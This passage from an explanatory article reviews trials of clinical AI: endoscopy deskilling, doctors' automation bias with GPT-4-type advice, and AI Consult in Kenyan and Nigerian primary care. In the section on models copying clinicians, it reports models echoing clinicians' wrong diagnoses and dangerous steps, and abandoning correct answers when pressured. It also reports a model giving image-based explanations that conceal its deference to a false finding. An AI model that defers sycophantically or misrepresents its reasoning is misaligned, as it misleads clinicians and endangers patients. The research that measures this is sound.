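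The third row is based on a point Budzyń and colleagues make about earlier trials, in which endoscopists often worked with AI for some patients and without it for others. If using AI weakens their unaided performance, this comparison overstates AI's benefit. The VA study largely avoids this problem because its comparison facilities didn't receive the AI, so 45% is probably the best estimate. It is still rough because it combines an American gain with a Polish loss, and the uncertainty in the loss alone gives a range from 32% to 75%.

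A hospital that owns the system should rarely come close to any of these thresholds. If the AI were unavailable for 5% of colonoscopies, average detection would still rise by about 4.4 points. A doctor who splits the week between a clinic with AI and one without it could come much closer, and detection would fall only for patients at the clinic without AI.

Robert Wachter, who investigated the UCSF overdose, asks whether this loss of skill matters. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, he says new technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm, as the stethoscope did. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, argues that AI is different because its performance can change over time and people must supervise it. On that view, the skill matters even if the AI is never switched off, because a doctor who can't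 find polyps unaided would struggle to notice when the software starts missing them.

### What pilots do to stay in practice

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on an automatic system to control the plane's speed, didn't realise they had set it wrongly, and let the plane become too slow to stay in the air.

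Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. Pilots also train in simulators, and the European Union requires 48 hours every three years. Ong and colleagues recommend similar measures for medicine, including a minimum amount of unaided practice, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced periods without AI. They would also give trainees access to AI only after the trainees have basic competence. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend sessions with the AI off, as do Levartovsky and Kopylov.

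None of them cites a trial showing that such sessions preserve clinicians' skills. The closest evidence is incidental and comes from the Polish endoscopists, who performed 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction. That is far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to require, yet their unaided detection still fell. If that fall was deskilling, practice alone did not prevent it. The endoscopists in Okumura's study also had plenty of unaided work and did not decline, but the study had no group that always used AI, so it is unclear whether the practice protected them.

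Unaided sessions also deprive patients of the AI's help. Assuming the gain seen at the VA, switching the AI off for 10% of colonoscopies would lower average detection by about 0.5 percentage points. If this fully prevented the loss seen in Poland, and the AI was otherwise unavailable 5% of the time, it would recover only about 0.3 points. To be worthwhile, the sessions would therefore need another benefit, such as showing who needs training or keeping endoscopists alert to polyps the software misses. Simulators could provide some of that practice without withholding the AI from any patient.

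## Diagnosis with a language model and who judges first

Unaided sessions take the tool away for whole cases. A milder option is to have the clinician commit to an answer in every case before seeing the tool's. This order probably matters most with a large language model, an AI system trained on text, because it can read a patient's history and write a diagnosis with reasons and a plan, which can leave the doctor with nothing to do but agree. A tool that draws a box on a colonoscopy video still leaves the endoscopist to decide what is inside the box.

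In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and let them use it as they liked, so the trial did not set whether the doctor or the model judged first. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial included 50 doctors, and the median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

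### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more structured way of working would help. They instructed a custom version of GPT-4 to analyse the case itself, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, and comment on each diagnosis.

Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, took part between December 2024 and January 2025. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

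Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 27 of the doctors to see GPT-4's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system and read its analysis, after which they could revise their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw GPT-4's analysis | 82% |
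| Doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives 90% for GPT-4 alone, which appears to be the median.)

Doctors did better with GPT-4 whether they or the model judged first, but not better than GPT-4 alone. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is suggestive at best.

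The 75% in the top row comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who went on to see GPT-4's analysis, not from a separate control group. Some of their improvement to 82% may have come simply from looking at the case again.

At face value, the doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis closed a little over half of the 12-point gap between unaided doctors and GPT-4, and those who saw the analysis first closed about four-fifths. This is probably because GPT-4 was better than the doctors at these cases, so the more they relied on it, the better they scored. The researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the trial measured the benefits of relying on it much more than the risks.

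### When the model copies the doctor

When doctors answered first, GPT-4's opinion may not have been independent of theirs. GPT-4 was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but the person running the sessions noticed that its analyses looked much like what the doctors had just typed.

Everett and colleagues therefore sampled 58 completed cases after the trial, 29 from each group, and checked how often GPT-4's list of five diagnoses included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when GPT-4 had received the doctor's answers. When GPT-4 had received only the case, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group on the same case only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small and covered only two of the trial's six cases, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference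 between 48% and 3%.

A doctor who judges first does so independently, but the model can lose its independence if it sees the doctor's diagnosis. The doctor may then mistake the model's agreement for confirmation. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and when both are wrong they name the same wrong disease one time in ten. If they work separately, a diagnosis on which they agree is right more than 99% of the time, and disagreement exposes 98% of the doctor's mistakes. If the model instead copies the doctor in half of all cases, a shared diagnosis is right only 88% of the time, and disagreement exposes only 49% of the doctor's mistakes.

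The software can easily fix this by sending the model only the case and holding back the doctor's answer until the model has finished. This is more reliable than instructing the model to ignore the answer, because the model can't copy text it hasn't received. Some of the doctors who broke the trial's rules accidentally withheld their answers by pasting in only the case.

Newer models copy clinicians less, but some still do. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases. Each model diagnosed every case alone and then again with a clinician's reasoning attached. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it themselves. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points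 when it answered immediately and by 1.7 to 4.4 points when it reasoned for longer first. Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

The models also repeated some of the clinician's proposed next steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of those steps at least once, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%. If the software must show the model the clinician's reasoning, it can at least add a sentence saying that the clinician is not confident in it. Adding this sentence restored the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 had dropped, but did not reliably stop it from repeating the most dangerous steps.

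Models that resist copying a clinician's wrong diagnosis can also resist correction. Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, they accepted it in only about 27% of cases. This resistance is tolerable in a second opinion because the doctor makes the final decision, but it is a bigger problem if the doctor expects to settle disagreements by discussing them with the model.

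Even a recent model may defer to a person in some settings. Roy and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave it a false finding. The model dropped a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a statement from a radiologist, but in one of 13 when it came from a software tool. The pilot was small, and the two versions of the finding differed in more than their supposed source, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the gap.

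### What wrong advice does to trained doctors

The opposite danger is that doctors adopt the model's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2026). The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished.

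Half of the doctors received GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that a trained doctor should be able to identify. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

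| Result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases they affected. That average includes doctors who never opened the recommendations.

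Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors degraded performance by inducing automation bias. They are probably right, but no group worked without the model, so the doctors who were shown errors may have done worse partly because they didn't get correct advice, rather than only because the errors misled them.

The trial shows that doctors were still vulnerable to errors they should have been able to spot after 20 hours of AI training, including practice in evaluating a model's output. It doesn't show that such training is useless, because every participant had received it and there was no untrained group for comparison.

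The benefit of clinical experience is less clear. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to their doctors' scores. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. But *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists in the same experiment fell from 81.3% correct to 24.8%, almost as far as the beginners. Experience may protect people only once they have a great deal of it. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. It also found that trainees relied on the tool differently from fully trained clinicians.

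### What committing first protects and what it costs

A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the model's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but were surprised to find it in doctors too. A recorded first answer also lets a hospital see who made a mistake, which is one reason Amoei and colleagues want doctors to record their judgement in every case before seeing the model's.

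Answering first gives doctors only partial protection. Among the doctors in the Everett trial who did this, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw GPT-4's analysis and fell in 12. The overall effect was good, but some doctors replaced a better answer they had already committed to with a worse one.

Doctors who answered first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for those who saw GPT-4's analysis first. This difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute and a half is easier to justify for a puzzling illness than for a sore throat.

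A more serious drawback is that people become attached to their first answer, as may have happened in the mammography experiment that made participants answer before seeing the software's marks. Doctors can also undervalue good advice when they haven't already committed to an answer. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes an experiment by Pranav Rajpurkar's team with 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but using it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight.

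In live consultations, it may be hard to control whether the doctor or the model judges first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient, so the doctor has no obvious point at which to commit to a diagnosis. The paper reports signs of over-reliance.

However, seeing a model's work first doesn't always change what doctors do. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists saw patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation, and a statistical classifier could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot. The researchers see this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the model wrote. That is reasonable, but the notes would also look alike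 if the doctors ignored the chatbot or if it told them only what they would have found anyway.

### Other ways to prompt independent thought

Designers often hope that an explanation will help doctors notice when a model is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* sets out the case that a plain-language explanation can help a doctor understand and verify the reasoning behind a diagnosis. But an explanation can also persuade, and in the experiment Columbia describes, doctors deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came before their own judgement.

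A written explanation may not reveal why the model gave its answer. After Claude Opus 5 accepted the radiologist's false finding, its stated reasons usually cited the image. It first described the diaphragm on one chest image as normally curved, but after the false finding it reported that the normal curve was lost. A doctor who read only the second explanation would have seen a confident description of the image and no sign that the model had changed its answer.

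Displays of uncertainty have done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Some doctors saw only the recommendations. Others also saw a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

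That is encouraging, but the traffic light doesn't necessarily make doctors think more independently. They may just distrust the recommendations it flags, in which case three more models have done the checking. The errors were also easier to catch than they would be in a hospital, because the researchers inserted them and the three rating models weren't particularly likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own on a hard case, other models may well make the same one, and the light could then be green. Rajpurkar's results are another reason for caution, since the radiologists did worse when the AI gave them uncertain predictions.

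Cognitive forcing is a more direct approach that adds a step to make people reason before they settle on an answer, such as committing to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. The evidence is mixed. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which training in cognitive forcing strategies failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Everett and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that forcing steps built into the software can reduce over-reliance on AI. The two results are compatible, because remembering to be careful is harder than using software that delays showing its answer.

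### What changes as models improve

The trials by Everett and Qazi used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models now outperform. Better models make fewer mistakes, which changes how useful it is for clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

Suppose that a doctor working alone is right in 750 of 1,000 cases. When only the model is right, doctors who commit to a diagnosis before seeing its answer switch to that answer 60% of the time, and doctors who see its answer first accept it 80% of the time. When only the doctor would have been right, those who commit first adopt the model's wrong answer 10% of the time, compared with 50% for those who see it first. These percentages are invented, and they assume that committing first makes doctors much less likely to adopt the model's wrong answers.

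| Model right | Only the model right | Only the doctor right | Correct if the doctor commits first | Correct if the doctor sees the model's answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 150 | 150 | 825 | 795 |
| 870 | 200 | 80 | 862 | 870 |
| 970 | 230 | 10 | 887 | 929 |

Committing first clearly leads to fewer wrong diagnoses when the model is no better than the doctor (top row). The order hardly matters when the model is somewhat better. When the model is nearly always right, committing first leads to 42 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 cases, because the doctors reject a lot of good advice and have few bad recommendations to catch.

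The errors that newer models still make may also be harder to notice. In the Everett trial, GPT-4 described a patient as feverish when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, and the doctor caught the mistake by checking the number in the case. Newer models may rarely make errors this easy to check. If their remaining errors are subtle misjudgements in unusual cases, a doctor can't find them by comparing the model's answer with the notes.

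In the bottom row of the table, when only one of the doctor and the model is right, the model is right 23 times out of 24. A doctor who knows this has good reason to defer at every disagreement, but will then let through all ten of the model's errors that only the doctor would have caught. If the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the model's, those ten cases still show up as disagreements, but the doctor's first opinion is no longer a good enough reason to overrule the model. Something else has to settle the disagreement, such as a further test or a colleague who has seen neither answer.

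## Language models that review the clinician's plan in primary care

The doctors who diagnosed cases with GPT-4 worked from written histories in which someone else had collected the facts. In a clinic, the clinician has to collect them, and a language model that reviews the record can check only what the clinician typed.

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has used a language model to review clinicians' plans for real patients since 2024. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of training, without a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the visit record, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the clinician the model's comments.

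### From a button to a background check

In the first version, the clinician had to press a button and choose what kind of feedback to get. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians mostly pressed the button for difficult or unclear cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong’o and colleagues warn of "overconfidence-related underutilisation". Clinicians who request feedback only when in doubt don't get it on mistakes they feel sure about.

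In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the button-activated version of the model. The physicians had safety concerns about the clinician's initial notes in 547 visits, most often because of an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of all visits, and its advice reduced a risk in only 118 visits.

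The model also gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67, although follow-up found no patient who came to harm. Clinicians therefore seem to have accepted more than half of the bad advice while correcting only about a fifth of the risky notes. This comparison may be unfair to them, because in 37 cases the model's error was omitting an important possible diagnosis, and a clinician who had missed the same diagnosis could appear to have adopted the omission.

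Penda replaced the button in January 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the new version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever the clinician fills in the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves to another field, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing the plan.

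Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a useful warning. A clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test showed anaemia with unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the record.

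With this design the clinician always decides before the model comments, but the model sees the clinician's diagnosis and plan, so its judgement is less independent.

### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software only logged the warnings it would have shown. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits.

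To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They knew nothing about AI Consult or the purpose of the study. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. These are the results from March onward, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool:

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | Visits needed to avoid one error |
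|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The two columns together imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so the tool prevented many errors but most remained.

A green grade from the model was only weak evidence that the clinician's decision was correct. When the final grade for the diagnosis was green, physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits. When the final grade for treatment was green, they found a treatment error in 33.6%. The grades were still informative, since the error rates after a final red were higher, at 46.2% for diagnosis and 68.1% for treatment.

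Some of these errors are probably differences of opinion. When two physicians scored the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. Random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced the improvement. A more worrying problem is that the physicians judged care only from the record. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it), and a fuller note can make the same care look better.

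OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who scored the records. Several of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, and most of the others work for Penda. Because the physicians didn't know which visits involved the tool, these ties are unlikely to have biased individual scores, but they could have influenced the choice of what to measure and emphasise.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

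### Signs that clinicians learned from the warnings

Clinicians' first drafts in the AI group seem to have become better during the study, whereas they should have become worse if clinicians had started to leave the checking to AI Consult. At the start, 45% of visits in this group received a red grade the first time the model checked some part of the record. By the end this had fallen to 35%, while in the group that never saw the warnings it stayed between 45% and 50%.

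Korom and colleagues found the same decline in red grades when they looked only at the history, where the clinician has had little earlier feedback. This suggests that the decline wasn't just the result of early warnings about the history improving diagnoses later in the same visit, which could happen without clinicians learning anything.

The clinicians may still have learned more about wording their notes to avoid warnings than about treating patients, since warnings would fall whether they started taking every patient's temperature or learned which phrases prevent the pop-up. The study also didn't test how these clinicians worked with the tool switched off, which is the comparison that raised concern about the Polish endoscopists. Still, AI Consult should favour learning over dependence because it comments on a decision the clinician has already made and gives a reason, whereas polyp software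 marks the spot while the doctor is still searching.

### A randomised trial of what happened to patients

A trial designed mainly to measure the benefit to patients followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

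Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the confidence interval includes no difference (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

This can happen when the two groups work in different places. The trial randomised clinical officers, not patients, and the patients ended up unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose, with invented figures, that one clinic treats sicker patients than another and has most of the clinicians with the tool:

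| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) | 8 in 800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 31 failures in 1,200 (2.6%) | 24 in 1,200 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics but looks harmful in the bottom row because most of the patients it was used for were sicker to begin with. Adjusting for clinic corrects this by comparing patients within the same clinic. Adjusting for clinical officer similarly corrects for the influence of a few clinicians with many patients and unusually high or low failure rates. Agweyu and colleagues don't say this is why their two results differ, but the uneven numbers make it likely.

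The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, though it doesn't establish a benefit. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that reduced treatment errors by 13%. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes a co-author's estimate that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. It also reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning that the raw count was higher with the tool.

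The clearest improvement was again in the records. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that it approved of the treatment plan were 71% higher with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 25% to 134%). Ratings of the diagnosis and the completeness of the notes improved by similar amounts. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on results like these.

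The improvement was less clear when the researchers counted particular decisions. Clinicians with and without the tool were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with fever, to prescribe malaria drugs without a positive test, and to diagnose high blood pressure. Some of these groups were too small to rule out a useful difference. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

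The trial may also understate the benefit of AI Consult. Many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used an earlier version, and if they retained what they learned from it, they would have performed better than clinicians who had never had the tool. Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, which left less room for improvement than at most clinics.

### Good warnings that clinicians only half followed

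The trial also examined what clinicians did with red alerts, the most serious warnings. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. This is very accurate compared with the prescribing alerts that hospital doctors override nine times out of ten.

Clinicians nevertheless followed only 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% in part and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered 71.6% of their responses unjustified.

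Clinicians dismissed the advice outright in at most 232 of the 716 unjustified cases, less than a third, and followed at least part of it in the rest. They typically seem to have done some of what the alert advised but left out something that mattered, for example by adding a diagnosis without the test needed to confirm it. Statistics that record only whether a clinician accepted or overrode an alert would count many of these cases as successes.

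An independent check corrects errors only if clinicians act on it. AI Consult comments after the clinician has decided, so every error it correctly flags is one the clinician has already made. Suppose it flags 80 of every 100 errors clinicians make. If clinicians correct an error whenever they follow an alert at least in part, they will correct about 61 of the 100. If only full compliance works, they will correct about 16. In the second case, a model that flagged all 100 errors would add only four corrections, while doubling the share of alerts that clinicians follow fully would add 16.

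The 2025 study suggests that compliance can improve. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red grade unresolved, and the rate was almost as high among clinicians who could see the warnings as among those who couldn't. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rates of unresolved red grades compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the group without AI. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

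Coaching was probably not the only cause, because during the first month Penda also fixed technical faults that had made alerts slow or unreliable. Ranking staff by how many red grades they leave unresolved also gives them a reason to resolve those grades whether or not they agree with the model. In the trial, by contrast, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice. The trial therefore reflects ordinary use better, and the lack of incentives may partly explain why the effect on patients was so uncertain.

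Some clinicians left warnings unresolved because they typed their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Others complained that the advice kept changing, or that the model warned against an injection even after they had recorded that the patient could not keep tablets down. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed by Michigan Public, said her team may see five or six patients an hour. She found about half of the recommendations helpful and the rest less helpful but seldom wrong. Clinicians can easily skip an important warning when it looks like advice that is correct but not worth their time.

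Penda staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the AI group during the 2025 study. In three cases, AI Consult had issued a warning that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. One of these patients was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The model had repeatedly advised giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing, but this was early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear properly, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In three other cases, the clinician and the model made the same error, such as one involving a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In the seventh case, the history or notes were too limited for the tool to help.

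### A second opinion in Nigeria

The Kenyan ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans all came from people who had only read about the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) added the opinion of a physician who had examined the same patient.

One study took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are often the only clinicians in rural clinics. Each worker saw a patient, wrote a plan, received comments on it from a language model, and then wrote a revised plan. A physician separately examined and treated the patient, so neither of the worker's plans affected care. The physician later compared both plans with their own, without being told which was the revised one. The plans were meant to appear in random order, but because of a software fault the order was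 properly random for only 491 of the 660 patients.

In response to the comments, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw little or no improvement in the revised plans. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the share was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, but the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

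The results for laboratory testing were no more encouraging. Abaluck and colleagues tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection, whether or not anyone had ordered the test. After reading the model's comments, the workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved some money. They also added 27 anaemia tests, which found one additional case, and 15 urine tests, which also found one. One worker dropped a malaria test that would have been positive but kept the drug, although the model's comments included advice to confirm a positive test before treating.

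To find out why so many changes achieved so little, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5, compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. On average the workers received almost four recommendations per patient:

| Effect on the worker's plan | Recommendations per patient | Share that workers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's plan | 1.32 | 34% |
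| Unclear | 0.45 | 19% |

The workers were barely more likely to follow helpful advice than unhelpful advice. Of the recommendations they followed, 58% brought their plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all the recommendations they received. They had been told that the model could be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with, but apparently they could barely tell which advice was helpful.

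The workers might have done better by following every recommendation. The model made an average of 0.66 more helpful recommendations than unhelpful ones per patient, but the difference was only 0.30 among the recommendations the workers followed. This comparison counts all recommendations equally, although they certainly differ in importance, and treats the physician's plan as correct. Still, a person who reviews advice adds safety only if they can distinguish good advice from bad, and rejecting two-thirds of it doesn't show that they can.

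### What the record leaves out

Three academic physicians in Kano also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, with two of them judging each case. They much preferred the revised plans and judged that revision lowered the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the examining physicians saw a drop of only four points, which was not statistically significant. The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers chose cases that the examining physician had rated as especially harmful or much changed by the revision.

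One explanation is that someone who grades a note can miss the same errors as the model, because both rely on what the clinician recorded. If a clinician doesn't ask about a symptom, the note can describe a simple illness that fits the diagnosis and contain no sign of the error. A physician who examines the patient may discover the symptom and see that both versions of the plan are wrong. This explanation applies most directly to the Kenyan ratings, because those physicians had only the clinician's record to go by.

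Missing information can't fully explain the disagreement in Kano, because the academic physicians also had the examining physician's notes and the test results. Abaluck and colleagues found that much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians gave more credit than the examining physicians did when the model prompted workers to treat it. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better. Or the examining physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that the treatment would work or that it was what the patient needed most that day.

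The same disagreement is a reason for caution about the red alerts in Kenya. The panel that found 71.6% of clinicians' responses unjustified had not examined the patients, and some clinicians presumably had unrecorded information that made the advice unnecessary. The panel also rated the advice as safe and appropriate, but a harmless test that nobody needs would meet that standard. Such a test would fail the stricter standard used in Kano, where a recommendation had to bring the plan closer to a physician's.

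A model can sometimes detect that a record is incomplete. Njeri told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. GPT-4o raised a yellow alert to check his heart because the heart rate in his record was high. She listened and heard a murmur, which the model couldn't have detected itself, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The 32% drop in history errors suggests that AI Consult often prompted clinicians to ask or record more.

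When Penda tested the tool, red alerts for missing parts of the history appeared too often for clinicians to realistically act on them all, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Clinicians can take alerts more seriously when there are fewer of them, but more incomplete histories then pass without a red alert.

Poor records and risky care also tend to occur together. In the safety review of the first version, physicians had concerns about 14% of visits with high-quality initial notes and 63% of those with totally inadequate ones. The model therefore has the least information about the visits that most need a check. Ordinary shorthand can also mislead it, as when it interpreted "FGC", which clinicians use for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

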